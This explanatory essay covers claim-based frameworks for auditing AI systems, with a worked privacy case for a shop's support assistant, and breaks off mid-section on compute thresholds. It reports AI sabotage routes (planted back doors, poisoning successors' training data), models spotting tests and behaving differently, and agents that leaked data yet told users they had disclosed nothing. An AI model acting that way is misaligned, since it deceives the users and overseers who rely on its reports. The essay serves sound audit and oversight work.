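# Claim-based frameworks for auditing AI systems

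## What an AI auditor checks: claims, arguments and evidence

A claim-based framework organises the audit of an AI system, or of the company that builds it, around a statement that other people want to rely on. The statement may be as broad as "this system is safe to deploy". Whoever makes the case breaks this statement into narrower ones, attaches evidence to each and writes down why the evidence supports it, so that an outsider can follow the reasoning and look for weaknesses. Safety engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence already work this way. AI auditors have only begun to, and people in the field disagree about how to conduct such an audit.

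### Audits and evaluations

In September 2026 six large technology companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Auditing and evaluation are different jobs, though they overlap.

An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. Researchers usually give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. The results show how those models behaved in those scenarios.

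An audit is a structured check of whether claims or practices meet stated criteria, carried out by someone independent of the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a qualified party who examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. An auditor may run tests or review tests that others ran, but may also interview staff, read governance records and inspect how the company trained its models. If an evaluation finds that a model rarely helps with requests to write malicious software, for example, an auditor would still want to know whether customers get the same model that the testers had, and whether the company withheld worse results from other tests.

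Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" broadly, to include the analysis of a company's organisation as well as its models. In the narrower sense, an evaluation is one kind of evidence that an audit may use. The narrower sense makes it easier to see which questions a test result doesn't settle.

The developer makes the claims and holds most of the evidence. The auditor examines the evidence and reports a conclusion. Most of the people who rely on that conclusion (users, corporate customers, investors, insurers, policymakers) never see the evidence, often for good reason, since it includes trade secrets, personal data and details that would help someone misuse the system. They also want different things from an audit: an insurer needs information to price the risk of a failure, while a public agency may just want to avoid repeating tests it lacks the staff to run. Independence matters to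 all of them, because when a company audits itself, readers have to trust that employees reported bad news about their own employer.

### From a broad claim down to the evidence

In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a report on the risk of its own models committing sabotage. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of it the same day. Together, the two documents contain an example of every part of a claim-based audit.

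A *claim* is an assertion that someone puts forward for others to accept. The *top-level claim* is the broad claim that the audit aims to support or refute. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's models would act on their own, against their developers' intentions, in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

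*Subclaims* are narrower statements that help to support a broader one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out three general subclaims. One is that Claude Opus 4, the main model at issue, was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. Anthropic also considered nine routes by which sabotage could contribute to a disaster, such as a model planting back doors in code or poisoning the training data of its successors. For each route, it made a further subclaim that Opus 4 added little risk.

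The *argument* is the stated reason why subclaims or evidence support a claim. Anthropic reasoned that if Opus 4 added little risk along each of the nine routes, then the overall risk of sabotage was low. This argument could fail even if every subclaim were true, because Anthropic might have overlooked a tenth route. METR assessed the argument separately and agreed with it.

*Evidence* can be test results, records, design documents, interviews, proofs or operating experience. To support the subclaim about complex tasks, Anthropic cited its finding that Opus 4 often made clear errors on long tasks. Elsewhere it cited the behaviour of models already in use and information about its safeguards.

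An *assumption* is a claim that people treat as true without justifying it. METR listed the assumptions it expected its assessment to rely on and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm them. One was that Anthropic had not trained or modified the model in a way that would silently reduce certain dangerous capabilities. If that had been false, a poor result on a capability test would have shown little about what the model could do.

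An *assurance case* is a document that brings together the claims, arguments and evidence supporting a top-level claim, and is called a safety case when that claim is about safety. Anthropic's report has this form. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) describes regulators who grant a safety certificate only when the argument in such a case satisfies them.

When a case sets out its parts separately, a reviewer can accept the conclusion and still reject some of the reasoning, as METR did. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR found the claim imprecise about which tasks it covered. It also doubted that the claim held for simple reasoning, such as a model noticing that it is being tested, which might not require writing anything down. These objections slightly lowered METR's confidence that the risk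 was low, but it still agreed with that conclusion. A reader with stronger doubts can trace which parts of the case depend on the disputed claim.

### Why a single test score rarely settles a claim

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues gave the example of a developer who claims to have built a system in accordance with its own ethical principles and the relevant laws. They thought that, for a complex system, such a claim would probably need many kinds of support. Suppose the developer instead offers only one figure, that the system refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests in a standard test. Some of the company's principles may well concern harmful requests, and the figure helps to support that part of the claim.

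Checking compliance with the law requires different evidence. Zhao (2026) explains in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events, a duty that begins to apply in December 2027. A refusal rate has no bearing on whether a system keeps logs, so the auditor would have to look at the design documents and the logs themselves. If one of the company's principles concerned personal data, the auditor would also need records of where the training data came from. The auditor needs this further evidence because much of the developer's claim is about what its staff did, and the test measured only what the system produced.

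Even a score that is relevant to the claim may describe the wrong thing. Testers often examine a model by itself, whereas customers use it with other software and safeguards. In their 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to draw a conclusion about a whole system or company from one of its parts. Their survey of current practice also found that test questions can leak into a model's training data and inflate its score, and that a test may fail to measure the property in its name. Most outside assessments covered a system at only one point in time, and companies often updated their systems without letting the assessors re-examine them.

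AI models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. METR listed this as one of its three significant issues with Anthropic's report. Training might have taught Opus 4 to tell a test from real use without visible reasoning, and Anthropic's argument relied heavily on tests of whether the model shared its developers' aims. Souly and colleagues checked for this problem in their own study by measuring whether their models could distinguish the simulated scenarios from real deployment.

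Test results are still valuable. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, told NPR that they are among the industry's best forms of evidence about the safety of its models. Despite its worry about tests, METR still judged the risk of sabotage to be low. No single score would have justified that judgement, which METR also based on its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4.

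### The 2020 proposal

In April 2020, Brundage and colleagues proposed using claim-based frameworks to audit AI. The group included OpenAI staff, academics from several countries and a specialist from Adelard, a British consultancy that works on the safety of engineered systems. More than 80 AI organisations had by then published ethical principles, but these were not binding, and outsiders had little means of checking whether a company followed them. The group drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technologies, laws and institutions around it rather than its publicity about safety. It made ten recommendations, the first of which was a task force to work out how third parties could audit AI systems and who would pay them.

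The proposal rests on verifiable claims, which are statements that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely to be true. A verifiable claim must be precise enough to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible finding would count against it. How certain an auditor can be varies from claim to claim. Brundage and colleagues distinguished verifying such claims from formal verification, in which a mathematician or a computer proves that a technical statement holds under given assumptions. Most of the claims that interested them could never be proved, and an auditor could at best show that they were likely or unlikely to be true.

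Brundage and colleagues list examples of claims that AI developers might make, and the examples vary in how specific they are. They include promises to follow stated rules on the use of data, to assess and report any harmful effects of a system on society, and to act in line with society's interests. An auditor could compare the promise about data with access logs and find a breach. It is hard to say what would breach the promise about society's interests, at least until someone specifies which interests are at stake and how they bear on the company's decisions. Brundage and colleagues themselves complain that such claims are often too vague for anyone to assess with the information available. Several of the examples don't meet their own definition and would need rewriting before an audit could start.

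They gave three reasons for wanting claims that outsiders can check. People affected by AI deserve to be able to scrutinise what developers say about it. Users, governments and campaigners could raise their standards for responsible development if they could check developers' claims. And without such checks, each developer might be tempted to cut corners on safety or privacy for fear that its competitors were doing so.

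AI had no established auditing techniques yet, so Brundage and colleagues looked to other fields. They pointed to two frameworks widely used in safety-critical industries, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Both let auditors use whatever types of argument and evidence suit the case, and Brundage and colleagues thought AI needed this flexibility because its problems are so varied and change so fast. For example, they suggested auditing self-driving cars and medical systems for safety and security, and search engines for harmful bias. Years of road tests may support a claim about a car, but search engines have no equivalent test, so an auditor might compare the results that different groups of people receive. The case for flexibility was brief, however, and relied on the frameworks' record in other industries.

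Third-party audits of AI developers have since begun. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access comparable to its own employees', as Infobae reported in *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The following month, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

There are three main views of how such an audit should proceed. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues proposed fixing the claim and letting the auditor use whatever arguments and evidence suit it. Zhao argues that nobody can check a claim about an AI agent until it specifies the policy at issue, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. Zhao also requires the rule for deciding to be fixed before any verdict. Others would have the auditor try to prove the claim false, much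 as penetration testers attack a computer system with its owner's consent. Brundage and colleagues recommended this approach in 2026 for audits of misuse and security.

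## How a broad claim is broken into parts that can be checked

Suppose an online shop uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about orders, refunds and deliveries. Its managers tell an auditor that "this support assistant does not reveal one customer's personal data to another". The auditor cannot check this claim as it stands, because it does not define "reveal" and no single test or record could show that it is true. Data leaks are a real risk with such assistants. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea gave three AI agents 12 routine tasks, including customer support and refunds. None of the agents completed every task both correctly and safely, even though nobody tried to trick them.

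Adelard developed CAE for safety cases, but the method also works for claims about privacy. The person making the case starts with the top-level claim and asks what would have to be true for it to hold. They then ask the same question about each subclaim, writing down the argument at every step. They stop when a subclaim is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support it directly, such as "Unit testing is complete", an example from Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*.

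CAE allows any form of argument. In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) derived a set of standard steps, or blocks, by analysing real cases. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) set out a stricter version of CAE that permits only five blocks: concretion, decomposition, calculation, evidence incorporation and substitution. They argue that this limit makes a case easier to build and clarifies what each step must establish.

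A block generally comes with a *side-warrant*, which is the reason the step is valid. Bloomfield and Rushby call it a side-claim. If C is the claim, S₁ to Sₙ are the subclaims and W is the side-warrant, a good step has this form:

(W and S₁ and … and Sₙ) implies C

In logic, W is another subclaim and needs support like the others. Authors write it separately because it explains why the other subclaims are enough. Sometimes the subclaims and the side-warrant together only make C likely. Bloomfield and Rushby would then have the author look for the missing statement and write it down, since otherwise the step contains an unstated doubt. They accept that an author cannot always find the missing statement.

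### Making the claim precise

A *concretion* replaces a vague claim with a more exact one, and the shop needs this step first. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a top-level claim should identify the versions of the system and its model, the tools it can use, the conditions in which it operates and the level of risk that counts as acceptable, among other things. The shop might write:

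> From July to September, version 4.2 of the support assistant, with the tools and access rights in its release record, revealed one customer's personal data to another in fewer than one in 100,000 sessions.

The assistant handled 3 million sessions in those three months, so the claim allows at most 29 sessions with a leak.

The shop also has to define a leak, and the definition has to cover more than outright disclosure. *Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) describes an automated questioner that tried to learn a patient's mental health condition from an agent handling insurance claims. The questioner could use direct disclosures and hints that built up over a conversation, and at one setting it succeeded 70 per cent of the time. The shop therefore counts a leak whenever a reply or email gives a customer a fact from the shop's files about another customer, or enough hints to work one out. It doesn't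 count facts that customers typed in themselves, such as the address of a friend they sent a present to.

The side-warrant for a concretion is that the exact claim covers what people cared about in the vague one. This can fail even when the exact claim is true. Customers who read "does not reveal" may not have understood it to allow 29 leaks. The shop also counts sessions, so a session in which the assistant emails out a list of 10,000 addresses counts the same as one in which it reveals a single postcode. The shop could address this by adding a second claim about how many customers any one leak exposed.

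Baek and colleagues faced a similar choice when they wrote the 5 to 15 marking criteria for each task. They preferred to ask whether any email contained an API key (a code that lets one program use another) rather than whether it contained sensitive information, because a factual question leaves less room for disagreement. But a criterion this narrow would miss a leaked home address.

### Dividing the claim and adding up the parts

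A *decomposition* splits a claim into subclaims by working through a list, such as the parts of a system, the stages of its life or the hazards it poses. The shop's list starts with the ways another customer's data could get into a reply. The assistant might look the data up in the shop's records, or the model might reproduce it from its training data, since the shop bought a model from a supplier and trained it further on old support chats. The shop has controls against both, but if one breaks, the number of leaks depends on how soon staff notice and repair it.

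| Branch | Subclaim | Sessions with a leak, at most | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to records | While the controls worked, the assistant almost never gave a customer data from another customer's records | 12 | Configuration inspection, penetration test |
| Recall of training data | While the controls worked, the model almost never repeated personal data from old chats | 6 | Records of the training data |
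| Detection and repair | When a control broke, staff noticed and repaired it quickly | 10 | Incident logs, sampled sessions |

The side-warrant for a decomposition is that the list of subclaims is complete. Suppose one of the shop's developers pasted a real customer's complaint into the assistant's standing instructions as an example of how to answer politely. The assistant could then quote the complaint to anyone without opening a record or recalling its training data, even if every control worked. All three subclaims would be true, but the top-level claim could still be false. Anthropic's list of nine routes to sabotage could also have been incomplete.

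A complete list can also fail if its items interact. When an author splits a claim by hazard, Bloomfield and Rushby ask for an argument that the case covers the hazards in combination as well as one at a time. For example, the shop might use the same software to strip names from its training chats and to watch live sessions for leaks. If the software misses names with unfamiliar spellings, the model may learn those names and the monitoring may then miss them in live sessions.

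A *calculation* derives a figure in one claim from figures in the claims below it. The limit of 10 for detection and repair comes from a calculation. The shop had two faults during the three months. Staff repaired each within 10,000 sessions, and engineers who replayed the faults found that each caused a leak in at most one session in 2,000:

2 × 10,000 × 1/2,000 = 10

Adding the three branches gives 12 + 6 + 10 = 28 sessions out of 3 million, or about 0.93 per 100,000, which is just under the limit.

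For a calculation, the side-warrant is that the formula suits the problem and that the figures count the same thing over the same period. Addition is safe here even if some sessions leaked in two ways, because counting a session twice can only make the total too high. The calculation would be wrong if the incident log recorded complaints instead of sessions. If only one affected customer in ten complained, ten complaints would mean about a hundred sessions with leaks. The figures are limits on the number of leaks. It is a separate and harder problem to work out how sure an auditor can be of each limit or of the total.

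### Connecting the evidence to the claim

*Evidence incorporation* links a piece of evidence to a claim about what someone measured. In the penetration test, for example, testers logged in as one made-up customer and tried to get the assistant to reveal another's records. The measured claim might be that the testers made 4,000 attempts in August and obtained no records.

The side-warrant concerns where the evidence came from. Bloomfield and Rushby want the author to show that the testers examined the real system, could reliably tell success from failure, and correctly followed a sound procedure. They recommend packaging the results with details of the test equipment and software versions, and adding a cryptographic checksum, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the files.

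The assistant's own account of what it did would not satisfy this side-warrant. *AgentTell* (2026) examined 4,663 sessions in which AI agents that browse the web had leaked private information. In 34.5 per cent of them, the agent told the user that it had disclosed nothing. One agent opened a website's guide for premium subscribers, which revealed the user's subscription to the site, and then assured the user that it had not shared the plan's name. The site's access log recorded the request. The shop's auditor therefore needs records of what the assistant opened and sent.

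A test can also end before anything risky happens. Baek and colleagues marked a safety criterion "NA" (not applicable) when the agent never took the step that could have caused a leak, and tracked how often this happened. If the shop's assistant crashed before looking anything up in 500 of the 4,000 attempts, those attempts provide no evidence about its access controls, and the measured claim should cover only the other 3,500.

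A *substitution* uses a claim about one property or system to establish a claim about another. Authors often need one directly above the evidence, to connect a measurement to a useful claim. In the shop example, the measurement is that the testers failed to obtain any records, and the useful claim is that the controls stopped the assistant from opening other customers' records. The side-warrant is that the measured claim is enough to establish the useful one, given how the system works. Here the shop would have to show that the test accounts sat behind the same controls as real accounts and that the testers tried the methods a determined customer would use. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that specialists write up this reasoning separately, so that the case can refer to it without including all the technical detail.

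They illustrate a failed substitution with an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft. It counted the bullet holes in damaged planes that returned and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engines, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But because these planes had survived, the holes showed where a plane could be hit and still fly. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended putting armour where there were no holes. The shop could make the same mistake if its software kept no log of sessions that crashed, because a sample from the log would then leave out the sessions in which something had gone wrong.

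### The evidence on each branch

The auditor starts the access branch by inspecting the database's configuration and finds that it rejects any request for a record outside the logged-in customer's account, whatever the assistant sends. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can always find reasons to trust a machine-learning system after the fact, because it lacks the kind of design that would provide them. They propose instead to place the system where it needs little or no trust. The shop's case is strong here because the database enforces the limit, so this part hardly depends on how the model behaves.

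The penetration test checks that the access controls work as configured. The auditor can also compare the list of records the assistant opened with the list of customers who were logged in. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) similarly counts a privacy failure whenever an AI agent fetches personal data beyond what its task requires, even if the agent never repeats it. This standard is stricter than the shop's claim, which concerns only what customers received. Checking which records were opened still helps, because the assistant cannot pass on a record it never opened.

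The lock does not help when staff have filed one customer's details under another's account. The shop compared the names and addresses in every record the assistant opened with the account holder's. It found 12 sessions in which a customer may have received someone else's details, and the limit on this branch comes from that finding.

For recall of training data, the shop's records show that it removed names, addresses and order numbers from its old chats before training. A later check found 300 personal details that the first pass had missed. The shop then searched all replies from July to September for those details and found them in six sessions. The search would not find data that the supplier had put into the model before selling it, so the case assumes that the supplier never had the shop's chats.

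On the last branch, the incident log shows when each fault began and when staff repaired it, but it cannot show a fault that nobody noticed. The auditor therefore also reads a random sample of sessions in which the monitoring software raised no alarm. The sample has to be large because leaks are so rare. According to *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a case is ready for a verdict when every branch ends in evidence, a stated assumption or a risk that the case's author has openly accepted.

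### The same case in Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw such a case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines six core elements, each with its own shape.

| Element | What it contains | Example from the shop's case |
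|---|---|---|
| Goal (rectangle) | A claim | "Staff repaired each fault within 10,000 sessions" |
| Strategy (parallelogram) | How the goals below support the goal above | "Argument over each way another customer's data could reach a reply" |
| Solution (circle) | A reference to evidence | "Penetration test report, August" |
| Context (rounded box) | Information that fixes the meaning or scope of a goal or strategy | The definition of a leak; the release record for version 4.2 |
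| Assumption (oval marked A) | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported | "The supplier did not train its model on the shop's chats" |
| Justification (oval marked J) | The author's reason for a goal or strategy | "The shop keeps its logs by session, so the claim counts sessions" |

Solid arrows lead from a goal down to whatever supports it, and hollow arrows lead to context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows may not form a loop, because a goal would then help to support itself. Context and assumptions apply to everything below the element they are attached to, so the shop needs to define a leak only once. A justification applies only to its own element. A small hollow diamond under a goal marks a line of argument that the author has not yet developed.

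*Combining Software Evidence* (Weaver, Despotou and colleagues, 2005) presents a GSN case for the controls of an industrial press. One claim in the case is that only a component failure could make the press close by accident after the point at which it can no longer stop. The paper supports this claim with a fault-tree analysis, which traces the combinations of faults that could cause an accident, and with tests aimed at that hazard.

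GSN and CAE are similar in practice. GSN's goals correspond to CAE's claims, its strategies to arguments and its solutions to evidence. Both let the author leave out the argument where the step seems obvious. A GSN goal may lead straight to other goals, and Adelard treats the argument in CAE as optional, though often good practice. One difference is that GSN has separate shapes for context, assumptions and justifications, while a CAE author can put these in the text of the claim. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, points to both notations in its *Annexe 5*, on assurance cases for AI.

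The larger difference is between GSN and the five-block form of CAE, in how they treat the reason a step is valid. SCSC gives the example of a strategy that argues from the elimination of all hazards, with the assumption that the engineers have identified all credible hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby treat that statement as a side-warrant, which the author has to support. In GSN, the shop could draw "we have listed every way that data could reach a reply" as an assumption, and the diagram would follow the rules. In the five-block form, the same statement would have nothing beneath it, and the case would be visibly unfinished unless the author marked it as an assumption there too. A careful GSN author can get the same result by making the statement a goal and supporting it. But GSN does not require this, and the completeness of the list was the weakest point in the shop's decomposition.

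Weaver and colleagues accepted that the goals in a GSN case may make the conclusion only probable, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to guarantee its conclusion wherever possible. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) objects that GSN leaves important matters to expert judgement, including whether a goal needs all of its supporting goals or just one, and how to combine pieces of evidence that depend on each other. SCSC settles part of this by treating two strategies under the same goal as both necessary, but its core rules contain no method for weighing two tests that share a weakness. SCSC also warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

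### Changing the evidence and keeping the claim

If the company that hosts the shop's database forbids penetration tests, the auditor could instead use the access log, which lists every record the assistant opened and the customer who was logged in at the time. Only the evidence and the steps directly above it would change. The subclaim about access to records, the limit of 12, the calculation and the top-level claim would all stay the same.

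Those steps do need new arguments. For the penetration test, the shop had to show that the testers had examined the real system and had been as inventive as a determined customer. The log covers the real sessions, so the shop no longer needs that argument. But it now has to show that the log is complete and that nobody could have edited it, and the auditor will want to know who writes it. The log suits this claim because it concerns a period that has ended. If the shop wanted to claim that the assistant would resist intruders next year, three months of ordinary customers' questions would be weak evidence.

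The replacement may also make the case more fragile. If one piece of software writes both the access log and the incident log, a single bug could now spoil the evidence on two branches. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without checking for common causes of failure like this one. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend evidence of different kinds, because further tests of a kind that a system has already passed add little when another success is no surprise.

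The problem is harder if the shop has lost the records of how it cleaned its training data. Testers could instead feed the model the opening lines of old chats and see whether it completes them with customers' details. The subclaim about recall can stay the same, but these tests show only how the model responded to certain prompts, not which details went into it, as the records did. The shop would have to argue that the prompts were at least as likely to draw out personal data as anything customers typed, and it would need a new basis for the limit of six sessions. If the tests could support a limit no lower than eight, the total would rise to 30, and the top-level claim would no longer follow.

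Other replacements change the claim itself. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers often compare an AI system with the people or software it replaces and conclude that it is no worse. The shop might find that its assistant leaks less often than its human staff, but this would not show a rate below one in 100,000 unless someone had also measured the staff's rate.

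### A test of the wrong version

Suppose the penetration testers worked in August on a copy of the assistant that the shop had set up for them in June. The copy was version 4.1, but customers had been using version 4.2 since 1 July, which added a tool that finds orders by postcode. "Penetration test of the support assistant" concludes that the testers obtained no records. A reader who saw only that conclusion would have no reason to doubt it.

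In the CAE case, the evidence has a side-warrant that the testers examined the deployed system. To support it, the shop has to produce the version numbers from the test report and its release record, and the auditor sees that they differ. A GSN diagram can also expose this mistake. The top goal's context includes the release record for version 4.2 and applies to everything below that goal, and SCSC's rules do not allow the supporting argument to contradict that context.

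The structure also shows which parts of the case are affected. The test still supports a claim about version 4.1, but the case needs one about version 4.2. The other two branches are unaffected because they do not use the test. The access branch now depends more on the configuration inspection, so the auditor would want to know whether that inspection covered the postcode tool. The shop has lost some of its evidence that the assistant didn't leak data, but nothing has shown that it did.

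The shop could repeat the test on version 4.2. It could also add a substitution, arguing from the old version to the new one, with the side-warrant that none of the changes affected access to records. Many updates would meet that condition. If version 4.2 had only changed the colour of the chat window, a list of the changes might be enough to show this. But a tool that searches orders by postcode does affect access to records, because neighbours can share a postcode. An auditor could record this as a defeater, a specific reason to doubt the step, and the shop would have to answer it or run the test again.

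This works only if the side-warrant is precise enough. If the shop writes only that "the testers examined the support assistant", the statement is true of both versions and the mistake goes undetected. Even a matching version number may not be enough for an AI system. Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on models that other companies maintain and may update without notice, so the owner cannot freeze the system that the auditor approved. The shop's assistant could still be labelled 4.2 after the supplier had changed the model inside it. The side-warrant therefore has to identify the supplier's model as well as the shop's software, and the shop needs a dated record from the supplier to support it.

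## The case for letting auditors choose the evidence

The shop's auditor could replace a penetration test with an access log and keep the claim the test supported. People who favour open evidence see this freedom as the main attraction of auditing by claims. They point to industries that have moved away from detailed rules, and they argue that AI changes too fast for anyone to list the right evidence in advance.

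### From detailed rules to safety cases

Early safety laws dealt with known dangers one at a time. When the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in 1862, it blocked the mine's only shaft and 204 miners suffocated. Britain then required every seam to have at least two ways out. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces how such rules developed, and some of the early results were good. Boiler explosions in Britain killed 636 people between 1866 and 1875 but 185 between 1886 and 1895, although factories were by then running boilers at higher pressures.

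Lessons from past accidents are less useful when a machine is unlike any built before. British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases for their designs in the 1950s, after the accident at Windscale, and legislation introduced in 1965 required them to. The early cases were narratives explaining a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, Britain considered adopting an American reactor that used computers for some functions, including emergency shutdown. The engineers had no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they began requiring an explicit argument connecting the evidence to the safety goals.

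The offshore oil industry changed later. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. Parliament passed a law along these lines in 1974, but oil and gas platforms stayed under an older system of work permits. In 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people.

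Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, found that many of the regulations imposed solutions when they should have set objectives, and that changes in technology had made them outdated. He saw "a danger that compliance takes precedence over wider safety considerations" (quoted in Spencer 2023, *Assurance by Principle*). Cullen recommended safety cases built around goals, and the industry adopted them. According to Rushby, the industry's reportable accidents fell by more than 75 per cent within a decade.

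That fall is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for safety cases. A disaster on this scale would probably have made operators more careful under any system, and Rushby offers no comparison with a similar industry that kept its detailed rules. Civil aviation is some evidence for detailed rules. Its software guidelines, DO-178C, list 71 objectives for the most critical programs, and Rushby knows of no serious aircraft incident caused by a fault in the kind of software they cover.

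Aviation's list had trouble with new methods, though. An earlier edition let manufacturers use an alternative method if they could explain why the result would still be safe. But it never explained why its own methods made software safe, so manufacturers had no standard of reasoning to match. The 2011 revision suggested an assurance case as one way to give the explanation. Fixed lists seem to work best for systems that resemble earlier ones, but frontier AI models, the most capable at any time, often differ considerably from their predecessors.

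Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases for frontier AI in 2024, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has also worked on them. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on developers to agree on how to attack the reasoning in one another's safety cases before a new model is first used, as Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Anthropic's sabotage report, which METR reviewed, shows that a developer can already write a safety case.

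These proposals don't specify who should choose the evidence. In a traditional safety case, the developer chooses and justifies the evidence, and a regulator decides whether the case is convincing. An AI developer given that choice could pick the tests on which its model did best. Brundage and colleagues would therefore have auditors define the measures and criteria themselves, rather than only check the approach the company selected. The case for leaving the choice of evidence open is much stronger when the auditor makes the final decision.

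### Principles Based Assurance

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has built its Principles Based Assurance scheme on these ideas. The NCSC did not design it for AI, and it covers connected products in general, such as cameras, routers and office software. But it shows what happens to claims and evidence in a scheme that people can use.

The NCSC was responding to a long series of disappointing security evaluation schemes. The United States launched the first standard scheme for evaluating computer security in 1985. An international scheme, Common Criteria, followed in the 1990s, and Britain added a lighter one in 2011. According to Spencer, each became known as slow and costly, and people found vulnerabilities in products that Common Criteria had certified. Officials also worried that a manager could buy a product because it had a pass-or-fail certificate, even if a better uncertified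 product was available, and then blame the certificate if something went wrong. Britain stopped producing Common Criteria certificates in 2019 and announced the new approach in 2021.

A *principle* in this scheme is an outcome that a secure product should achieve. The NCSC uses CAE to break each principle into claims and draws the reasoning as a *claims tree* with the principle at the top. In *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality*, the NCSC official Duncan A explains that the published principles were too imprecise to be the starting point for a repeatable case. The manufacturer then writes claims for its own product. It can refine the NCSC's claims or, for a new kind of product, propose different ones. According to *Inside the NCSC's Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT)*, a blog post from the British standards body BSI, such changes are acceptable as long as they do not weaken the principle.

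The NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) gives five claims under one of its principles, "enable the logging and monitoring of security events". This table shows evidence that the maker of a security camera might offer for each claim.

| Claim | Possible evidence for a camera |
|---|---|
| The maker has defined all security events | A design document that lists events such as failed logins and changes to settings |
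| The product logs each event when it happens | A test in which someone triggers every event on the list and reads the log |
| The maker has defined the format of the log | The technical specification |
| The product protects the log against tampering | An attempt to alter an old entry from an administrator's account |
| Only authorised users can read the log | The access settings and an interview with support staff |

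The NCSC does not prescribe anything in the right-hand column. It mentions document inspection, interviews and audits of test results as examples, and says the type of evidence can vary. The claims can vary too. For example, a cheap camera might have no room to store a log and instead send each event to a server the customer owns. Its maker cannot promise that only authorised people will read files on the customer's server, so it could claim instead that the camera encrypts each event and sends it only to the address the customer has set. An evaluator would then have to decide whether this claim still serves the principle.

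Evidence can also count against a claim. Suppose the tester finds that the camera logs changes made on its own settings page but misses those made through a phone app. The camera would have failed under the older schemes, but here the report describes a risk that the product has not been shown to manage: someone with the app could switch off recording and leave no trace. A hospital might block the app, while a corner shop might accept the risk. The claims tree shows how the missing log entries bear on the principle.

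None of the five claims requires anyone to read the log, so the buyer still has to do that even when all five are supported. This is not a mistake by the NCSC, since the principle only requires the maker to enable monitoring, but a hospital that never opened the log would gain little from it. Spencer similarly warns that a product might use all the techniques listed under an earlier set of principles without there being a strong argument that it achieves the outcome.

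The scheme sets no minimum level that a product must reach. In 2022, Duncan A expected the NCSC to issue a certificate once an approved laboratory had validated a report, but the certificate would confirm only that the laboratory had followed the proper process. BSI describes the version now in use as having no certificates. Either way, the buyer has to read the report. BSI approves of this because buyers have different priorities. A transport company may care most about keeping a service running, and a school about keeping data confidential.

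This requires a lot from buyers. Spencer recommended that the NCSC test whether customers understand the reports and watch how they use them in real purchases. He studied the scheme's design and pilots, which came too early to show whether buyers made better choices. He also observed that a scheme without yes-or-no answers does not fit easily into strict regulation. A public authority deciding whether a company may release an AI model ultimately needs a yes-or-no answer, so somebody would have to decide how many unproven claims are too many.

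The scheme would also examine only part of what people want to know about an AI product. The 2025 document covers attacks through public connections, mainly the internet, but not how well a product does its job. Tests under it could show that outsiders can edit the logs of the shop's support assistant, without showing whether the assistant gives customers false information about refunds.

### When a fixed criterion goes out of date

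One argument is that AI changes quickly, so a criterion that is sensible when regulators write it can soon become misleading. Compute thresholds are a good test of this argument. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. As Kumar and Manning (2025) explain in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while the US government chose 10²⁶ for its AI Diffusion Framework. Training compute is a convenient measure because it usually rises with the cost of training, so small companies stay below the threshold.

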